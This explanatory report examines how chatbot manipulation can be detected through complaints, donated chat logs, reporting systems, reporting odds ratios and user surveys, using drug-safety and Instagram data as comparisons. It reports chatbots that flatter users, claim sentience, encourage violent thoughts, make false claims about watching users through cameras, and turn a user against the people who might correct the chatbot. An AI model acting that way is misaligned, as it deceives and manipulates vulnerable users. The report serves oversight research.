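People then labelled 560 messages without seeing the model's labels. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.613. The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of the messages, compared with about 48.9% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.57. Half of the 560 messages were chosen at random, and in that half the model applied a code 49 times and the human majority 25 times. The percentages the model produced for the full logs may therefore be much too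 high, at least for some codes. For the most serious subjects, the researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 as expressing suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 as expressing violent ones.

The model classified 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as implying that the chatbot was sentient, and 37.5% as finding grand significance in the user or the user's ideas. It classified more than 70% as sycophantic in some way, but that category includes simply restating what the user had said, which polite assistants do routinely. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users. Two of the 19 people supplied 48% of all the messages, so totals across the logs largely describe those two. Even some hand-checked results are unclear. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in 33.3% of cases in one place and 17% in another.

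The individual logs are more convincing than the percentages because they show how the chatbot affected someone, which a complaint that ChatGPT "made me paranoid" would not. One user, who was discussing whether AI is conscious, brought the chatbot articles and objections from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed all of this and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". This is manipulation by almost any definition, since it gave the user a false reason to fear the people who might have corrected the chatbot.

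| Question | Complaint alone | Complaint and chat log |
|---|---|---|
| What did the chatbot say? | The user's memory of it | The exact words |
| Who raised the idea? | The user's impression | Usually visible, if the log goes back far enough |
| How often did it happen? | "Always" or "constantly" | A count |
| Did the user object? | The user's account | Visible, with the chatbot's answer |
| Did the chatbot cause the harm? | The user's opinion | The order of events, but not what would have happened otherwise |
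| What happened afterwards? | Often described | Visible only if the user told the chatbot |

Companies can also use chat logs to correct a complaint without discrediting the person who made it. Several Replika reviewers believed that staff were watching them through their cameras, because the chatbot had told them so. Namvarpour and colleagues think the chatbot probably made this up. Someone who read only the review might dismiss the user as confused, but a company that checked the log would find that its chatbot was frightening people with false claims.

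Chat logs are also incomplete. When a ChatGPT user regenerates an answer or edits a message, the conversation splits into branches, and Moore and colleagues could analyse only one branch of each conversation. If Dana kept regenerating an answer until the chatbot praised her bakery, the researchers might see only the praise. Five of the 19 people supplied only one conversation each. Logs also contain little about the user's health before or after the chats, and they leave out offline conversations, such as one with a sister at dinner.

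Interviews can fill in some of that. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people about how their beliefs and feelings had changed. Moore and colleagues say that many of their participants took part in these interviews, and that the interviews supported the logs. That is some reason to trust accounts that come without logs, although people willing to share their logs and be interviewed may be more reliable than most.

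### Where the records agree

In the Replika reviews, Brooks's account and the donated logs, chatbots carry on after the user resists and make false claims about themselves. Replika claimed to see through cameras, and in all but one of the 19 logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. The Utah complaint about a son turned against his parents resembles the allegations in the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI.

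Other findings each come from a single source. Only the Replika reviews describe sexual advances that led to a request for money, although De Freitas and colleagues found other kinds of emotional pressure in companion apps. Only the donated logs show that conversations lasted longer after a romantic message, by a factor of more than two. But people who are in love with a chatbot may talk to it longer whatever it says.

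The agreement among these records is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people appear in several of them. Brooks gave press interviews, helped found the support group, and helped connect Moore's team with participants. Some people who donated chat logs had already appeared in news stories. One person's experience could therefore count as a database entry, a Human Line case, and a chat log. The Replika reviews are the most independent of these records, because they cover a different product and end in October 2023.

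### When complaints changed a product

Replika is also the clearest case of a product that changed under outside pressure. Reviewers had complained of sexual harassment since its release in 2017. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of monthly reviews, apparently in December 2022, when the company let male avatars send erotic selfies, as female ones already could. The press covered the story, and Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The company then restricted erotic role-play, and Namvarpour and colleagues found that harassment complaints fell significantly afterward.

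The reviews may have helped to alert journalists, but Namvarpour and colleagues don't trace that connection, and five years of reviews had not been enough by themselves. The fall in harassment complaints may also look larger than it was, because their chart shows these complaints as a share of all reviews. The removal of erotic role-play was controversial, and if its fans posted many angry reviews, the share would have dropped even with the same number of harassment complaints.

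Character.AI, another companion app, announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18 after lawsuits and wide coverage of a 14-year-old user's suicide. In both cases the company acted after a regulator, a court or the press got involved. There seems to be no documented case of an FTC complaint or a database entry alone leading a company to make a chatbot less manipulative.

### Proposals for a shared channel

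A single place to report faults might help complaints reach someone who can act on them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built a shared system. The existing forms collected between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and eight passed reports on to other organisations. The Anthropic and Google forms in the survey accepted only reports of vulnerabilities, a term that usually refers to security flaws. OpenAI's form for reporting content accepted safety incidents, but it didn't allow anonymous reports or pass reports on.

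In FLARE-AI, the reporter first answers a few questions about the type of problem, and the form then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. The software produces a report in a standard machine-readable format, which the reporter can download or send to several developers and databases at once. FLARE-AI accepts any "flaw", including behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone and effects that break only an unwritten rule, so manipulation would qualify.

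Longpre and colleagues ran their user tests with security researchers and professional testers, who reported flaws they had already found. Developers told Longpre's team that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it, because the same Claude model may run on a website or inside another company's product. Someone like Dana would have much less information to put in the form, and might know only that she was using the app on her phone.

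The most useful evidence of manipulation is the conversation itself, but sharing it creates a privacy problem. A report sent to five organisations gives each of them a copy of an intimate chat, which may include details about relatives who never agreed to share them. Being able to download a report without storing it anywhere gives the reporter some control, but only until she sends it.

Submitting evidence can also put the reporter at legal risk. Distributing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the reason, and child safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that people might accidentally distribute it when reporting it. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. The problem could arise with companion apps, since 21 of the Replika reviewers said they were minors, and some users described sexual role-play that continued after they gave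 their age.

Complaint collections could also be flooded with false reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI agents could write convincing ones, which attackers could use to distract regulators from real incidents. Requiring a log of the conversation would not stop this, because software can invent a log as easily as a complaint. The company that ran the chatbot could check the log against its own records, but it may be reluctant to confirm a report that damages its reputation. The paper suggests confidential reporting, as in aviation, to reduce that reluctance. However, confidentiality would make it harder for outsiders to see whether anyone had acted on a report. When the paper appeared, no government or company had committed to responding to the incidents that independent groups collect.

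*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for accepting such costs. Reporting systems can be expensive to set up and maintain, but they can reveal harms that nobody anticipated. Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised cases with independent researchers, including borderline ones in which nobody reported harm. That would include some users who never complain, but the companies would still decide which conversations counted as borderline.

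## What drug-safety and social-media reporting show about missing and biased reports

AI companies seem never to have published how many manipulated users complain, but research on drug safety and social media gives some idea of how many may not. Drug regulators rely on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and researchers have often studied how many go unreported. Instagram once asked a random sample of users about their bad experiences, and one of its consultants compared the answers with the number of reports.

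### How many side effects nobody reports

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had searched intensively for side effects in hospitals or general practice. In the median study, 94% of those side effects had never reached the official reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

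A company could not use the 94% figure to estimate the number of cases from the number of reports, because small differences in the under-reporting rate near 100% change the estimate greatly. If 94% of cases go unreported, 60 reports represent 1,000 cases. The same 60 reports would represent about 333 cases at a rate of 82% and 3,000 at 98%.

Serious reactions aren't reliably reported either. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction were reported to the national programme. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

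The review is 20 years old and mixes very different methods, but there seems to be no better overall figure. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still lists the unknown extent of under-reporting as a major limitation of spontaneous-reporting databases. A newer comparison from China, *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, covers only cancer drugs, but it shows how reports can be biased as well as incomplete. The last column assumes that monitoring also found every case that staff reported.

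| Severity | Found by active monitoring | Reported spontaneously | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95 | 15 | 16% |
| Moderate | 45 | 20 | 44% |
| Severe | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| All | 160 | 50 | 31% |

Someone who saw only the reports would think that 30% of reactions were severe, when the true share was 12.5%. A chatbot company that relied on complaints would probably also overestimate the share of severe cases, because it would see many reports of crises but few of everyday flattery.

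Most of the people who failed to report in these studies were trained professionals. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked under-reporting to professionals' knowledge and beliefs about reporting. Some feared looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion, and others thought it nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was to blame. Dana would have both doubts about her chatbot, and she would have no professional duty to report it despite them.

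### Instagram's survey and its report button

Arturo Bejar ran user safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and later advised Instagram. In the *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience in any given week. Only 1% of those users reported it, and 2% of those who reported it got the content removed. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would get the content removed.

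The 51% comes from a survey in summer 2021. According to slides from Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, each person in a random sample answered questions about five of 22 possible issues, ranging from unwanted sexual advances to crashes and too many ads. The figure is therefore not a rate of serious harm, and few people would file a report about too many ads. But asking everyone about all 22 issues would have produced a higher figure. Bejar's email to Mark Zuckerberg, published in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), gives the 1% and 2% without explaining how they were measured. Bejar also had some stake in the argument, since he had built earlier safety tools that the company later dropped.

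Instead of reporting, people most often blocked or muted the account, and the next most common response was to close Instagram. A chatbot user who feels pressured can also close the app, and staff would see only a short conversation.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021) estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of content views on Instagram. In the survey, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls aged 13 to 15 said someone had bullied them in the past week. Part of the gap arises because Meta counted views and the survey counted people. Somebody who looks at 1,000 posts a week, each with a 0.055% chance of being bullying, has about a 42% chance of seeing at least one bullying post.

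The rest comes partly from Meta's definition, which counted only content that broke its rules. Bejar says Facebook knew by 2015 that well over 90% of the issues people reported didn't break any rules. The content looked harmless to outsiders in half of the experiences that teenagers flagged as most intense.

These figures allow a rough estimate for a chatbot. Suppose it has 100,000 manipulative conversations in a month, users notice the manipulation in 20% of them, and 1% of those who notice report it:

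100,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 200 reports

If users notice 20% of cases and report 1% of those, the company would receive reports of 0.2% of cases. Fewer would reach the right team if staff filed some under "tone" or "other". The 1% comes from Bejar. The 20% is invented, though it is not far from the 15% of participants who mentioned a hidden motive in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. The company can't work out the number of cases from the number of reports alone, because 200 reports could mean 100,000 cases at these rates, or 8,000 cases if users noticed half and reported 5% of those.

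### Finding a signal without counting the victims

Drug regulators usually don't know how many people took a drug or how many it harmed, so they can't calculate the rate of harm. Instead, they compare the mix of complaints across drugs. If an unusually large share of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, the drug deserves a closer look. *A real-world disproportionality analysis of mepolizumab*, for instance, compared reports on one drug with reports on all others in the US database.

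The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio (ROR). Here is an example for an invented chatbot company that has received 2,000 reports about a new model and 12,000 about its older ones.

| | Reports alleging manipulation | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New model | a = 40 | b = 1,960 |
| Older models | c = 60 | d = 11,940 |

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc = (40 × 11,940) / (1,960 × 60) ≈ 4.1

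The odds that a report alleges manipulation are about four times as high for the new model. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, analysts calculate a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale:

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ≈ 0.206

95% interval = exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × SE) ≈ 2.7 to 6.1

*Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* uses a common rule that treats a result as a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower limit is above 1. The invented case easily meets both conditions.

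A little algebra explains why the method works without knowing how many people used each model, and also why it can fail. For each model, let N be the number of conversations, m the share with manipulation and o the share with some other fault. Let r and s be the chances that users report the manipulation and the other fault. The expected number of manipulation reports is Nmr, and the expected number of other reports is Nos. With 1 for the new model and 0 for the older ones, N cancels out:

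ROR = [(m₁ / o₁) / (m₀ / o₀)] × [(r₁ / s₁) / (r₀ / s₀)]

The left-hand bracket describes how the models behave and the right-hand one how people report, but the reports measure only the product of the two.

Publicity can therefore produce the same ratio of 4.1 with no change in the model. Suppose the new model manipulates people as often as the older ones did. If it has 1,000 manipulative conversations and 1% of those users complain, the company receives 10 reports and the ratio is about 1.0. Then a newspaper runs a story about the model's manipulative replies, more users recognise what happened to them, and 4% complain. The company now has 40 reports and a ratio of 4.1. The interval doesn't account for this change in reporting, because it allows only for random error.

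Drug researchers call this the notoriety effect. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists it with several related problems but does not measure them. In the spillover effect, publicity about one drug raises reports about similar ones. A scandal over one companion app might likewise raise reports about its rivals. In the Weber effect, reports rise soon after a launch and then fall, so a decline in complaints may mean only that the product is no longer new.

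A masking effect can also hide real problems. If one older chatbot had been notorious for flattery, the older models might have drawn 240 manipulation reports out of 12,000. Their share would then be 2%, the same as the new model's, so the ratio would be 1 and the new model would not be flagged.

Fixing other faults can also create a misleading signal of manipulation. In the example with only ten manipulation reports, if the new model has half as many other faults, other reports fall from 1,960 to 980. The ratio then rises to about 2.0 with a lower limit just above 1, which is enough to count as a signal.

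The ratio is still useful because it is very easy to calculate and staff can use it to decide where to look. They could then check whether the rise began before the newspaper story, and compare random conversations from the new and old models.

### Who reports, and what they get wrong

The mix of people who report can change without any change in the product. In the European database, the growth in reports after new rules took effect in 2012 seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions. A chatbot company that made its report button more visible should expect a similar jump, with a larger share of minor complaints.

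Many reports also lack basic facts. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that reports were 30% complete in the Canadian and US databases, 40% in the British one and 51% in the Danish one, though the information requested differed between databases. Complaints about chatbots probably have similar gaps, such as a missing model version.

People who report harm honestly can still be wrong about its cause. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a diabetes drug trial in which investigators attributed five deaths to the treatment without knowing which patients had received the drug. Three of the five had been taking a placebo. Chatbot users can make the same mistake, for example by blaming a chatbot for a divorce that followed months of chatting.

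Reporting forms can also cause errors. Bejar says that platforms often force people to misdescribe an experience to fit a category in the rules, as a ChatGPT user would by choosing "Safety or Legal concern" to report a guilt trip.

Deliberate campaigns are harder to quantify than honest mistakes. In the invented case, just 30 members of a single forum could turn ten manipulation reports into 40. Software might catch copied wording or a burst of new accounts. But people who organise can still be sincere, as many of those who demanded GPT-4o's return presumably were, and deleting every coordinated report would remove theirs too. Staff would do better to count each campaign once and examine the conversations behind it.

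Too many reports can bury the useful ones. If 200 genuine reports of manipulation arrive among 20,000 complaints and staff can read only 1,000 at random, they will see about ten. Bejar's team at Facebook partly addressed this problem by adding options that matched what teenagers felt, such as "someone was being annoying." Fewer reports then needed review, and reviewers had more time for the ones they could act on, though Bejar gives no figure for the reduction. The same idea could work for chatbots if users had a "too flattering" button and those reports went to the team that studies tone, leaving threats and self-harm to the safety reviewers.

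### Testing whether the button does anything

Users may also stop giving feedback if it seems to have no effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Ricks and McCrosky of the non-profit Mozilla tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons changed its recommendations.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups and, for five of them, added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. In four of those groups the button sent YouTube a real signal, and in the fifth it secretly did nothing. The sixth group had no extra button. Research assistants then compared 44,434 pairs of videos, each pairing a video a user had rejected with one YouTube recommended later, and judged whether the two were too similar. A model trained on their answers estimated whether the videos were too similar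 in the rest of the 163 million pairs.

Engadget gives the share of unwanted recommendations that each signal prevented.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains that the dummy button was essential because recommendations similar to a rejected video became rarer over time anyway. Without the dummy group, even a useless button would have seemed to work. Mozilla's conclusion that the controls are inadequate is more debatable, since someone who dislikes one horror video may still want others and may have kept watching them. The volunteers also chose to join a study about unwanted recommendations, so they probably cared more about the problem than most viewers.

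The study also offers some evidence that people give more feedback when it takes less effort. Participants with the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 for those without it. This difference was not statistically significant because people varied so much. It became significant when Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times (the rates were then 50 and 23). Excluding people based on the outcome can bias a comparison, so it is plausible but not certain that the button doubled feedback.

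About five in six participants should have had the button, but only 6,147 people used it to reject at least one video. A company that counts clicks therefore mostly measures its most active users. It would learn more by counting how many different people complain.

Offering people help may do more to get them to finish a report form than making the form shorter. At Facebook, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds finished an early version of a form about bullying. A later version had more steps but offered help suited to the answers, and 82% finished it. The later version also covered more kinds of problem, so the help may not explain the whole increase. By Bejar's figures, Instagram users would have had to file 50 reports on average to get one post removed, which could discourage them from reporting.

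### Asking people who didn't complain

Bejar wants regulators to make social media companies continuously survey random users and publish the results. A chatbot company could do the same, surveying people a week or a month after a conversation, whether or not they had rated it.

Good survey questions would describe events without asking people to diagnose manipulation. Instagram asked users whether anyone had insulted, threatened or excluded them, among other things. A chatbot survey could ask, "In the last seven days, did the chatbot try to keep you talking after you said goodbye?" Facebook's researchers included the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" because people might otherwise report older incidents as if they had happened in the past week. Asking each person about only five of the 22 issues kept the survey short.

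Instagram also surveyed a holdout group of users who had not received the recent well-being changes. Compared with this group, significantly fewer of the other users reported seeing disturbing violence, but they worried more about privacy. OpenAI could similarly survey both groups in an A/B test. Bias affecting both groups equally would largely cancel out, and the company would learn something that thumbs ratings and return visits did not show in April 2025.

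A survey can also estimate under-reporting if it asks people whether they reported what happened. In the example with 200 reports, if a survey found a 1% reporting rate, the company could estimate that there were 20,000 noticed cases (200 / 0.01).

Surveys miss people as well. Only 67.5% of respondents to Instagram's survey finished it. Suppose a chatbot company invites 10,000 users to a survey, 2,000 answer, and 100 of those (5%) describe pressure from the chatbot. The true rate among all 10,000 is 1% if none of the other 8,000 felt pressured, but 9% if 10% of them did. Users who left the product in disgust may never see the invitation, and those most attached to the chatbot may want to protect it.

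Mistakes in the analysis can be just as large. Bejar first told Zuckerberg that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in a week, but the corrected figure was 13%. According to his notes, the higher figure was a percentage of only those users who'd had some bad experience. About 54% of the age group had, and 54% of 24.4% is about 13%. The survey slides describe the age question differently, so it's not entirely clear how the error arose.

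A fixed list of questions also finds only the problems its writers thought of. *National safety monitoring of vaccines* makes this point about a Canadian programme that searches hospitals for preselected reactions, such as seizures. It says voluntary reports remain essential for spotting new or unusual reactions. A chatbot survey would likewise need an open question at the end, and the company would still need a report button.

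Surveys also work better for common experiences, such as excessive praise, than for rare ones. When an experience is rare, a few mistaken answers can outnumber the genuine cases, just as a classifier's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections.

### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

A pill keeps the same formula for years, so regulators can wait for reports to accumulate. But OpenAI's flattering April update lasted less than a week, and the company changed the system prompt partway through. A complaint about "ChatGPT, last spring," without a version or exact date, can't go into either row of the table. Dana's three months of nightly reassurance might span several versions, so no single version may be responsible.

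A doctor can see a rash and a stranger can report a public post, but usually only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot. Unlike a drug regulator, however, the company knows how many conversations each model has had. It can calculate reports per million conversations, although publicity would still distort that rate, and it can scan a random sample of conversations itself. Outsiders can only look at the proportions of different complaints.

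People may never recognise that a chatbot has manipulated them, and this is the most important difference from drug side effects and bad experiences on Instagram. Hazell and Shakir's 94% concerns side effects that somebody could find by looking, and Instagram's 1% concerns people who already knew they'd had a bad experience. Neither figure includes manipulation that nobody notices, so a chatbot company should expect to miss more than either suggests, and a survey wouldn't find the unnoticed cases.
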